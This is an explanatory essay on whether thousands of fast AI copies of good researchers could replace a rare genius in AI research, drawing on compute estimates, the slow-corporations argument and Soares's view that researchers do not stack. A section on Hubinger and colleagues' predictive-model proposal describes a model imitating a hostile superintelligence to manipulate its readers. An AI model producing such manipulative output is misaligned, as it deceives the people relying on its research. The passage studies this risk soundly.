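# Can many fast copies of competent researchers replace rare genius?

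## Number, speed and quality of researchers

AI companies now hand a growing share of their own research to AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, where the share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, its owner can make thousands of copies and run each one faster than a person thinks. It does not follow that these copies would make up for a lack of exceptional talent.

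Suppose a laboratory can train an AI to work like its ordinary good researchers, but not like its best one. It can run 10,000 copies of this AI, each at 30 times human speed, so the copies do 300,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. Could the laboratory do without its best researcher?

### Imitation learning and its expected ceiling

Imitation learning means training an AI to reproduce what people do. The developer collects records of people at work, such as essays, programs, proofs or moves in a game, and adjusts the AI until its predictions of each next step are close to what the person did. Large language models begin this way, by learning to predict the next word of text that people wrote. An AI trained to imitate researchers would learn from their papers, code, notes and messages.

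Many people expect training by imitation to reach only typical competence, because it rewards resemblance rather than success. In an example from the blog Wyclif's Dust, imitation rewards an AI for completing "2 + 2" with "4" because many people have written that, while reinforcement learning, which rewards the AI for succeeding at a task, rewards "4" because it is correct. So when most of the people being imitated are wrong, imitation rewards their mistake. Outstanding researchers are also rare in the records, and a predictor of typical behaviour is least likely to reproduce the moves that set them apart.

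A pure imitator also struggles on long tasks, because it sooner or later drifts into a situation that no demonstrator faced. With nothing to copy, it makes errors that lead it further astray. Research consists largely of situations that nobody has faced before.

Even so, this limit is less strict than it seems. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) presents a small mathematical model of the problem. Each question in the model is a list of features with values of +1 or −1. Each feature has a hidden weight, and the right answer is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by its feature's value. People observe the answers to a few questions and guess the rest, while the AI learns only from the answers people write down. If one person writes down everything she has observed, the AI ends up with exactly her beliefs, errors included, but the result changes when there are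 two people.

Suppose an experiment has three settings, each of which adds its effect to the result when on and subtracts it when off. The true effects are 5, 2 and 1. These numbers are only for illustration, but the pattern of settings is Cunningham's.

- Researcher A runs the experiment with everything on and gets 8, then with the second setting off and gets 4. She now knows that the second effect is 2 and that the other two add up to 6. With nothing to tell them apart, she guesses 3 for each.
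- Researcher B gets 8 with everything on and 6 with the third setting off. He knows that the third effect is 1 and guesses 3.5 for each of the others.

With only the first setting on, the correct result is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. A guesses −2 and B guesses −1. An AI that learned from both sets of records has enough information to work out all three effects, and it answers 2. Neither demonstrator could have given that answer, and averaging their guesses would not have produced it either.

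Cunningham calls this interpolation, and he describes four other ways an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. The simplest is removing noise. People disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers, and an imitator that gives the average answer removes the random part of the error. Specialization also helps, since people tend to write about what they know. Hydrologists write the typical answer about water and entomologists write the typical answer about insects, so an imitator of typical answers will sound like a specialist in both. An AI might also start with better priors (assumptions about which patterns are likely) and so fit a pattern that the people who recorded the data had missed. Cunningham knew of no clear example of this in language models.

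The remaining route relies on tacit knowledge. People recognize good work more reliably than they produce it, so an AI that has learned their judgements can search for work they are likely to rate highly. Cunningham cites an experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time, although the human writers may not have been trying to meet the raters' standard.

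How far any of this reaches towards genius depends on what the AI has to beat. Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance:

- **Weak:** the AI's error is smaller than the error people make on average.
- **Medium:** it is smaller than the error of their averaged answer.
- **Strong:** it is smaller, over all questions, than that of the best single person.
- **Super-strong:** it is smaller than that of a team in which the best person for each question answers it.

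Cunningham argues that imitation can easily reach the weak, medium and strong grades by removing noise and combining specialities. The super-strong grade requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. A great discovery seems closer to the super-strong grade than to the strong one, because it often concerns a single question on which nearly everyone errs in the same direction, and averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person.

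By the same mathematics, an AI can also do worse than the people it imitates. It does worse on new questions if they write down only part of what they observed, and worse on their own specialities if they write freely about things they do not know. Incomplete records are probably the bigger problem for research, because scientists publish what worked and seldom record the ideas they quickly dropped, or why they dropped them. A laboratory's records may therefore contain the least about what its best researcher does best.

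Developers no longer rely on imitation alone. Chan and colleagues describe how recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether the attempts succeed. This procedure does not cap the AI at the level of a demonstrator, but it needs fast and trustworthy feedback, and in a field such as biology the feedback may be slow, noisy or expensive. "Good but not great" therefore describes AI better in fields where success is hard to check than in theorem proving. The premise here is that the AI equals good researchers, falls short of the best, and has only number and speed to make up the difference.

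### Four terms, and Bostrom's three forms

**Number** is how many researchers or copies work at the same time. A laboratory with 10,000 copies can try 10,000 variants of a training method at once if it has enough computers to run the experiments.

**Speed** is how much thinking and work one researcher or copy gets through per calendar day. At 30 times human speed, a copy does a month of human work in a day. Adding more copies cannot make up for low speed when each step depends on the one before. If a proof needs thirty ideas in sequence and each takes a person a day, one copy at that speed finishes in a day, while a thousand copies at human speed still need a month.

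**Quality** is how good each researcher is, regardless of how fast they work or how many there are. With the same data and machines, one researcher may find an explanation in a year that another would not find in ten years.

**Research taste**, one part of a researcher's quality, is the ability to choose problems and experiments well and interpret the results correctly. A researcher with twenty promising ideas and enough computing time to test only one shows taste by picking the idea that works. Recognizing that an odd dip in a curve is a discovery rather than a bug also takes taste. AI systems may have some of this ability. Chan and colleagues point to work in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed.

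The philosopher Nick Bostrom made similar distinctions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group or system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually build the others, so all three could eventually achieve the same things. But he also thought that a quality superintelligence could directly solve problems that speed or number alone could not, for practical purposes, solve. The laboratory in the example has a modest advantage in speed and number, but no quality beyond what its good researchers already had.

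An AI's speed is hard to compare with a person's. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that people think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. A copy of a model that runs day and night at 83 tokens per second produces 30 times as many each day. But a model's token may accomplish less than a token of human thought. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's model GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person one hour. At that rate, the same copy does only between one and nine days of human work per day.

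### How many copies could run

Training a large model takes far more computation than running it, so once training ends, the same hardware would be able to run many copies. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, calculates how many.

Let *p* be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Producing one token takes *kp* arithmetic operations, where *k* is a constant. Training uses *m* tokens for every parameter, so *mp* tokens in all. Each training token costs three times as much as a token in ordinary use, because training also has to pass corrections back through the network, at about twice the cost of the forward pass. The whole training run therefore takes 3*kmp*² operations. If it lasts *N* seconds, the hardware performs 3*kmp*²/*N* operations per second, and dividing by the cost of one token gives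 the output of the same hardware once training is over:

tokens per second = 3*mp* / *N*

The constant *k* cancels out, but *p* remains. A bigger model needs more compute per token, but the hardware used to train it has grown by more than that increase. The larger cluster can therefore run more copies of the big model than a smaller cluster could run of a small one.

The post assumes that a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time of writing, or 10²¹ operations per second, run for a year, about 3 × 10⁷ seconds. It sets *m* at 20, following the "Chinchilla" study of how best to spend a training budget, and *k* at 4, which allows for chips that achieve half their rated performance. That is enough computation to train a model with about 1.1 × 10¹³ parameters. The same chips can then produce about 23 million tokens per second, enough for roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each.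 The author concedes that a quarter of the world's chips is probably too much to assume and that many of those chips lack the memory for a model this large. However, techniques that make models more efficient to run would raise the number of copies.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day with the hardware it already uses to run its models. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher-day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per researcher-day gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million.

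The LessWrong post's figure of 23 million tokens per second comes to 2 × 10¹² tokens a day, enough for 4 million researchers at Chan and colleagues' rate of tokens per researcher. So one company's hardware now yields about five times as many researchers as the post expected from a quarter of the world's chips. Most of the gap comes from the size of the model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token, while the post's hypothetical model uses 11 trillion.

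The conversion from tokens to researchers is the least certain step in all such estimates. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI was 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises the possibility that the first AI able to automate all of AI research would need thousands of seconds of thinking to produce what an expert produces in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, about as many researchers as the leading companies already employ.

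The laboratory with 10,000 copies is a cautious example compared with these totals. Its 300,000 researcher-equivalents would use about 1.5 percent of OpenAI's daily tokens at Chan and colleagues' rate, and 15 percent at the top of their range for tokens per researcher-day. Supply is also growing. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough copies of top models to match the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much in that year as raw computing capacity did.

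The copies still have an opportunity cost. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a laboratory that uses its copies for research gives up paying customers.

More seriously, these calculations measure output in tokens and take its quality for granted. They count 10,000 copies as 10,000 researchers, although the copies all start with the same abilities and ten times as many researchers seldom make progress ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues concede that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. The LessWrong post puts the same assumption in a footnote. Its author writes that if number and speed cannot make up for a lack of intelligence, humans will dominate AI research until the AI systems finally "get it", and the systems will then take over by a huge margin.

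### What it would mean to match a genius

Suppose the laboratory's best researcher would make a certain discovery in two years on their own. The copies could match that in at least three senses, and might succeed in one but fail in another.

Fast copies of a competent researcher might eventually make the same discovery as a rare genius. If each copy thought 30 times as fast as a human, it would have 600 years of thinking time over twenty calendar years. If the copies still had not made the discovery by then, that would be good evidence that some discoveries are beyond competent researchers, however many there are.

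The copies might make the discovery as soon as the best researcher would. In two calendar years, 10,000 copies thinking 30 times faster than a human would each do 60 years of thinking, for a total of 600,000 researcher-years. But research also involves waiting for experiments. Chan and colleagues note that training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, and faster thinking doesn't shorten them. Two years leave time for at most eight such runs in a row. If the discovery depends on a sequence of large experiments, the best researcher's advantage is needing fewer of them, and fast thinking helps only to the extent that it improves the choice of the next one.

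Or they might produce the same total progress by other means. If the discovery would have made AI training ten times cheaper, about 24 separate improvements that each raise efficiency by 10 percent multiply to nearly the same gain, and good researchers regularly find improvements of that size. This is the easiest sense to satisfy and the hardest to define, because it needs a common scale for different kinds of progress. Chan and colleagues face this problem in their model of AI progress. They say it is unclear how to weigh advances that let an AI do the same task with less computation against advances that let it do a task no earlier system could do. The 24 small improvements would be enough for a company that wants cheaper models, but they may not help at all if the aim was to solve one particular problem.

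## The view that many fast copies would be enough

People who expect automated research to move quickly usually start from what copying and speed add to an already capable researcher. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines 100 million AI researchers, soon working at 10 to 100 times human speed, who fit a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year. He estimates that the copies would put in about a million times as much research effort as a leading laboratory does now, but he expects progress only ten times as fast because they would still share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. If effort is what counts, the forecast could therefore come true even with copies far worse than human researchers.

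Aschenbrenner pictures copies of Alec Radford, one of OpenAI's most admired researchers, and tells readers not to picture interns. Some of the advantages he lists would help merely good researchers just as much, but others would not.

### What copying and speed add to a good researcher

The most important claim here is that enough time can make merely good copies excellent. At 30 times human speed, a copy could do 30 years of study in one calendar year. Aschenbrenner expects the copies to read every paper on machine learning, think hard about every experiment their laboratory has run, and learn from each other's work. He thinks they would soon have the equivalent of "millennia of experience" and better intuitions than any person.

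An intern at a leading laboratory told Aschenbrenner that they had spent months suggesting experiments, and that their supervisor would reply that there was no need because the result was already predictable. The supervisor had developed that judgement over years of trying things out. If research taste is mostly experience, a good researcher who gets enough of it will become an excellent one. The gain could be large. Aschenbrenner quotes another AI researcher, Jason Wei, who thinks that people who can set up a big experiment correctly on the first try, by intuition, are worth 10 to 100 others.

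But the supervisor learned from years of experiments, and a copy that thinks 30 times as fast does not see 30 times as many results. Aschenbrenner suggests training the AI to predict the outcomes of millions of past experiments, checking each guess against the record and adjusting. That should work for the kinds of experiment in the record, but less well for new kinds. Experience is also not enough by itself, since many people work in a field for thirty years and few become outstanding. Extra years could take a copy further than these people if most of them stopped improving because of fatigue, teaching and administration, but would do little if they had reached the limit of their ability.

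The copies could specialize in different fields. A human laboratory that wants 1,000 people with ten years of training in a narrow field has to find 1,000 people who have each done that training. One AI copy could do the ten years of study in four months at 30 times human speed, and the laboratory could then duplicate it 1,000 times. Divided among the copies, the ten years of study would come to less than four days each.

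Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, builds on this idea in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), although he is only 25 percent sure that his overall picture is roughly right. He argues that because thousands of copies share the cost of training, a firm can afford to train them to doctoral level in every relevant field and in detail on every system it runs. He expects copies to differ in their skills and tacit knowledge, which take up a lot of a model's capacity, and to share most of their facts, which take up little. Llama-7B, a small language model, already contains more knowledge about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has.

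Copying an AI also preserves what it has learned on the job. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, that developers can copy an AI's memory along with its code, so a new copy starts with all the experience of the old one. Aschenbrenner notes that a laboratory could therefore train one new recruit and copy it instead of training 100 million. Patel extends the idea to teams. A firm could copy a group of AIs with complementary skills and set the copies to work on a thousand projects at once, which it couldn't do with an unusually good human team.

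Copying could produce better researchers as well as more of them. Suppose a laboratory trains 1,000 copies in different ways and one becomes noticeably better than the rest. The laboratory can replace the other 999 with duplicates of that one and repeat the process. But it is hard to tell which copy is better, especially in fields where it takes years to show that an idea is good.

Copies can also share what they learn far more completely than people can. Patel observes that top achievers in many fields are getting older, perhaps because it takes longer to learn everything earlier researchers found. Genewein and colleagues describe how AI copies could store and replay each other's experience. Identical copies could also pool the numerical corrections that training makes to a model, so that all learn from what each one does.

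Sharing everything also has drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make them. A laboratory notebook shows which experiment a colleague chose, but it may not show what the colleague knew at the time. They also cite Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep, abstract ideas partly because they can communicate so little at a time. Patel suggests in a footnote that firms may similarly want their copies to keep communicating in discrete symbols, not necessarily words, because having to compress a message can turn raw information into insight.

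With so much labour available, a laboratory could also check everything. Aschenbrenner imagines 1,000 copies each doing a month's work on the code for one experiment before anyone runs it, which would take a day at 30 times human speed. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments would cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Here number and speed do replace the carefulness of a researcher who rarely makes mistakes. If each check independently catches 90 percent of errors, three checks leave one error in a thousand. But checks by copies of the same model are not fully independent, and a mistake that all the copies are prone to make could survive any number of checks.

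By the standard Genewein and colleagues set, a superintelligent system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. Thirty thousand such experts would put in 300,000 researcher-years, as much as the laboratory with 10,000 copies gets in one year. In quantity of work, then, a laboratory without one outstanding mind would already be close to superintelligence by this standard. But the human side may recruit from the entire population, and the standard counts whichever does better, the best individual or a group of the best size, so the copies would still have to outperform geniuses.

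The number of copies should also keep growing. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better chips and software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a budget that pays for 10,000 copies today would pay for about 10 million in five years.

Aschenbrenner reports an objection to this view that he finds especially compelling, from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already do machine learning research, and if extra researchers sped up progress so much, these academics should be contributing more to progress at the leading laboratories. One possible reply is that academics lack the laboratories' chips, code and unpublished results, while copies inside a laboratory would have all three. But the laboratories also employ some of the best people in the field, so the comparison cannot separate the effects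 of talent and resources.

### The slow-corporations argument

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) compares three imaginary companies to consider how much a laboratory would lose if its researchers were slower, fewer and less able. It begins with this question because the answer is easier to imagine than what 200,000 researchers working at 50 times human speed would achieve.

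| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

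Working time in the table represents speed. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Companies with more working time have fewer chips, so all three have the same total computing for their experiments. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. It has about 300 experienced researchers and engineers and perhaps a fifth of the thousand best people in the world. Most of its other staff are typical technology workers.

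Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, to make as much progress as SlowCorp makes in its week. So he thinks NormalCorp's advantages let it make at least ten times as much progress over its full year. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is just as large in time and larger in number of workers. Greenblatt concludes that it should also progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times.

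The step from one comparison to the other assumes that the two are symmetrical. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans, whose researchers are only as good as the median human researcher, and who have about as much computing power as humans do. To these aliens, a company of ordinary human researchers would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to humans. Some of them might argue that faster and better researchers would hardly help, because computing power is what limits progress. If SlowCorp would do much worse than NormalCorp, those aliens would be wrong. Humans who make the same argument about AutomatedCorp need a reason to think that the benefits of faster and better labour run out at about the human level, rather than at the aliens' level or far above both.

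Greenblatt and Lifland concede several ways in which the two steps might differ:

- **Extra workers help less as a company grows.** Economists often describe this with a parallelization exponent, the power λ in the rule that *N* times as many researchers make progress *N*^λ times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland made SlowCorp only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp 50 times larger. The two steps are then worth about the same if λ is 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2.
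- **A week is an awkward length of time for people.** They lose much of it to getting started, so a year may be worth more than 50 separate weeks. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks if this affects the reader's guess.
- **The best researchers matter more than the median ones.** SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp mainly raises everyone else to a level that a few people at NormalCorp had already reached. The loss may hurt more than the gain helps.
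- **Companies may already balance labour against computing.** A farmer with a hundredth of the water grows much less wheat, but a farmer with a hundred times the water grows little more. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the computing used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve or so years to 2025 without making labour or computing useless.

They also make the large assumption that AutomatedCorp has overcome any lack of variety among its 200,000 copies.

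A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* calculated that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and asked what anyone would do with them. AI companies have adapted their methods to their own ratio of people to chips. SlowCorp would flounder partly because it has to use methods designed for different conditions, and it would do better with methods developed under its own. That part of its handicap is not evidence about AutomatedCorp, which would have plenty of time to adapt. This is a serious problem for the argument because it weakens the one guess on which the rest depends. When the commenter tried to imagine a SlowCorp that had adapted to its conditions, he no longer had any intuition about it.

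Another commenter suspected that a thousand groups working in parallel would find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and preferred a speedup of 10 to one of 20. The reply was that AutomatedCorp depends much more on its researchers' speed than on how many there are. Even with a λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many researchers would help only as much as a fivefold increase in speed, and its researchers already work 50 times as fast.

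Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate does not show whether the example laboratory could do without its best researcher, because AutomatedCorp changes number, speed and quality together. Its staff all match the world's best, unlike the laboratory's copies, and we cannot tell how much of the 20-fold speedup would remain without that advantage. By Greenblatt and Lifland's figures, the extra workers and the 50-fold increase in speed together provide about 160 times as much labour, before any change in quality. They still expect only a 20-fold speedup, so they must think that limited computing holds the company back considerably. If it does, choosing the right experiments matters more, and the best researchers are supposed to excel at that.

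One could apply the same method more directly to the laboratory's question by asking whether 80 of the world's best researchers could do in a week what 4,000 median researchers do in a year, with the same total computing. The 80 have a fiftieth of the people and a fiftieth of the time, and their only advantage is better judgement. It is hard to believe that they could match the larger group's total progress, and that supports the case for many copies. But some of that doubt comes from how little anyone can do in a week. The larger group's greater total progress also would not help if the goal were one particular discovery that none of the 4,000 would ever make.

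### Copying a good engineer

Greenblatt and Lifland assume that each extra worker helps less than the last. This happens in human companies partly because the best candidates are soon taken, a problem that a copied workforce would not have. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, defends the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI able to contribute to AI research would bring a period of rapid technological progress. When they presented the paper on an online forum, a critic objected to their default assumption that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better software). The critic wrote that two human researchers bring different ideas, training and backgrounds, while two copies of an AI are identical.

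Davidson's co-author replied with the example of Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher at a top laboratory. Suppose the laboratory could either make copies of Ava or hire the same number of extra engineers. The pool of talent is limited, so the average quality of the hires falls as the laboratory hires more, while every copy is as good as Ava. If Ava does 10 units of work a month, the next-best engineer 9, and so on down to 1, then the ten best engineers do 55 units in total and ten Avas do 100. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap widens with every further hire.

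The co-author conceded that the copies would start without new ideas or training of their own. But engineers often retrain and think of new ideas, and copies of Ava could do the same. The copies would also work on different tasks, so their output could add up even if putting many of them on one question would not improve the answer much.

The critic accepted that a few Avas would increase output roughly in proportion, but expected the gains to shrink as the number grew. A large software company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", with her blind spots built into everything it made. Giving the copies different tasks would not help if they tend to see the same opportunities. Epoch AI similarly argues in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams may duplicate each other's work, and that a second paper describing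 the same algorithm is worth almost nothing.

The critic thought that scientific progress seldom comes from one genius and more often comes from collaboration and fierce disagreement. On that view, the laboratory could manage without its best researcher if it had enough different people, but 10,000 copies of one good researcher would be a poor substitute for those people.

The example of Ava is most convincing when she is already among the best people available, because copying preserves her ability but doesn't raise it. A laboratory that can copy only its ordinary good researchers gives up the chance that one of thousands of new hires will turn out to be far better than anyone it has. To get the same chance from copies, it would have to train them differently and hope that some surpass the original.

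### Predicting years of human safety research

AI safety researchers have considered using AI that imitates researchers to get years of work done in their own field. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking a powerful language model to predict what human researchers would write about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

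Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of the world. To predict a text well, the model has to represent, at least roughly, the people and events that produced it. In their terms, a user conditions the model by supplying evidence about those events in the prompt. Suppose the prompt describes a researcher starting a project and asks for the results a year later. The model can answer well only if it predicts what the researcher would have done during that year. The user would then get a year of research in the time the model takes to write the answer.

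The prompt affects how good a researcher the model imitates. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution existed, as the writer of a typical article with that title would. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a respected alignment research group, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution. A model could likewise imitate a researcher having one of their best days every day, and get more done than the real person.

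More ambitiously, a user might prompt a model for what alignment researchers will have posted online by 2050. Models at the time did not seem to make real predictions of this kind. One often classified newspaper articles as fake when they were dated after 2022, but not when the same articles had earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training models on texts in date order, or labelling each text with its date and web address, so that a user could request a text from a particular source and year.

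Hubinger and colleagues think the method is safe only for work that people could do without AI. If a user asks for more than that, the model may predict that an AI wrote the answer. They give the example of chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. The same now applies to some mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow among the recent products of AI.

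An AI author is dangerous if the model predicts that the AI is hostile. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists and can make the world look however it likes, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will solve alignment this year. If the prompt shows that a solution has appeared, the model should treat the superintelligence as about ten times as likely as people to be the source. It would then write what such an AI might write to manipulate its readers. This would be harmful even if the model were not superintelligent, just as a person doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence would be a bad source of advice.

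Users can reduce the risk by describing a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But they can't reduce it below the model's estimate of the chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists. Hubinger and colleagues therefore set the upper limit at what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They hope this much research would be enough to align the next generation of AI, which could then help align the one after it.

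This limit restricts the researchers' speed more than their number. Asking for a longer stretch of research gives the imagined world more time to develop dangerous AI. The user can't avoid this by feeding one year's predicted results into the next prompt. A year of research that appears overnight is less believable than one that takes a year, so the model becomes more likely to predict that an AI produced it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest splitting the problem into parts and running many short predictions in parallel. The number of runs is also limited, because if each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of imitating a hostile AI, 10,000 runs would produce about one such imitation on average. The method therefore offers many researchers with a few years each, which suits problems that divide into separate parts. It could not solve a problem that takes one mind decades of connected thought.

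The method also requires a model that still predicts human work. Hubinger and colleagues say that none of their ways of keeping the method safe would apply if later training turned the model into something else. Developers now train their strongest models extensively on whether the models' own attempts succeed, so those models may no longer be predictors of human work.

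## The view that numbers cannot replace the best researchers

Ten thousand copies of a competent researcher can share a job only if it divides into parts they know how to do. People who doubt that copies could replace the best researchers think the most important research does not divide this way. In their view, somebody has to see a direction that others miss and follow it for years, and extra people can do little to shorten the work.

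### Researchers who do not "stack"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the leading researchers in AI alignment do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. He finds that each new researcher with their own vision pursues a new direction. He names five, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, and thinks that none of them speeds up the others much. Assistants and a few like-minded colleagues might make one such person twice as fast. Soares also tried several ways to get people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction, but none worked.

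He thinks this happens because there are many possible approaches and few people have an intuition that points to a plausible one. Most people, he says, cannot make progress without such an intuition. In his toy model, which he admits is crude, every visionary's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study, so a thousand visionaries would solve the problem no faster than one.

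This result depends on all the paths being the same length. Suppose instead that each path has a 10 percent chance of taking 10 years and otherwise takes 30, and that nobody can tell in advance which paths are short.

| Researchers on separate paths | Chance that at least one path is short | Average time to the first solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28 years |
| 10 | 65% | 17 years |
| 50 | 99.5% | 10.1 years |
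| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10 years |

Going from one researcher to ten saves 11 years, but going from 50 to 10,000 saves little more than a month.

One reader of Soares's post proposed a more optimistic model, in which path lengths average 30 years but follow an exponential distribution. A researcher who has not yet finished has the same chance of finishing in the next year, however long they have already worked. With *n* researchers, the first solution takes 30/*n* years on average, as if they had divided the work perfectly. But 10,000 researchers would then need about a day, which is absurd for a hard problem. If every path takes at least *m* years, the average time to the first solution becomes *m* + (30 − *m*)/*n*. With a minimum of 10 years, ten researchers need 12 years on average, and 10,000 still need just over 10.

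In these models, running copies faster helps much more than adding copies. Ten years of thinking takes four months at 30 times human speed, and Soares's 30-year path takes one year. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt the value of more copies, but not of faster ones, unless most of the path is waiting for experiments.

But the laboratory has two other problems. Ten thousand copies with the same intuition count as one researcher in the table, because they all take the same path. And if merely good researchers have no intuition that leads to a solution, none of their paths can succeed, however many copies there are and however fast they work.

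Soares adds that the first generation of researchers may be unable to see the right path, because people can see it only after growing up with the partial successes and failures of earlier attempts. Some readers saw this as a reason for optimism. Later researchers learn from each failed attempt where not to look, so people on separate paths help each other more than Soares allows. Fast copies might get through several such generations in a year.

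Another reader blamed the culture of the field. Alignment researchers enjoy inventing their own methods, he wrote, while academic journals force people to build on existing work. A laboratory could instruct its copies to build on existing work too. Soares has little hope for such incremental work, but in a later LessWrong debate, *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, a commenter who also wanted more work on foundations thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress does not help.

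### More time or more people

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) makes a similar claim about science in general, that an extra decade is worth much more than extra scientists. There were far more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, yet he does not think the world changed more in the later period. He admits he has only a distant view of most fields.

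He considers several explanations. Discoveries may build on each other in sequence, so that once the best people are working on the most important problems, the rest have nothing useful to do. Copies would face the same limit. But some causes may be specific to humans. Older scientists may resist a new theory until they retire, or an organization may allow only a few people to be important. A workforce of copies might avoid these problems.

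Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game to show how badly people combine their abilities. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played over the internet against a "World Team" that chose its moves by vote. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won in 62 moves. Yudkowsky estimates that the voters had 10,000 times as many synapses as Kasparov, but they could share their ideas only by talking. AI copies could have transferred chess skill directly from the best player to all the others. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the game much weaker evidence.

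In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen is impressed by how well the team did in the same game. Kasparov said he gained a decisive advantage only after move 51, and that he put more effort into this game than into any other. An earlier World Team had lost badly to the former champion Anatoly Karpov, and Nielsen thinks better coordination made the difference. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the team's official advisers, collected the best analysis from the public forum and from several grandmasters. She organized it into a public tree of possible moves and replies, so people didn't waste time on lines that others had already refuted. The team played every move she recommended from move 10 to move 50.

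Chess players who commented on Nielsen's account were less surprised. They thought Krush and a few strong players had done most of the work and the thousands of voters had contributed little. The format also reduced Kasparov's advantage. With a day for each move, his opponents could look up openings and try out moves on a board instead of calculating in their heads. One commenter said he could beat much weaker players blindfolded in ordinary games but struggled against them by email.

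So good players with enough time and a capable organizer came close to matching the best player in the world. This is encouraging for the laboratory, although the team's players had different styles and could check an idea by playing out the moves.

### When only the best work counts

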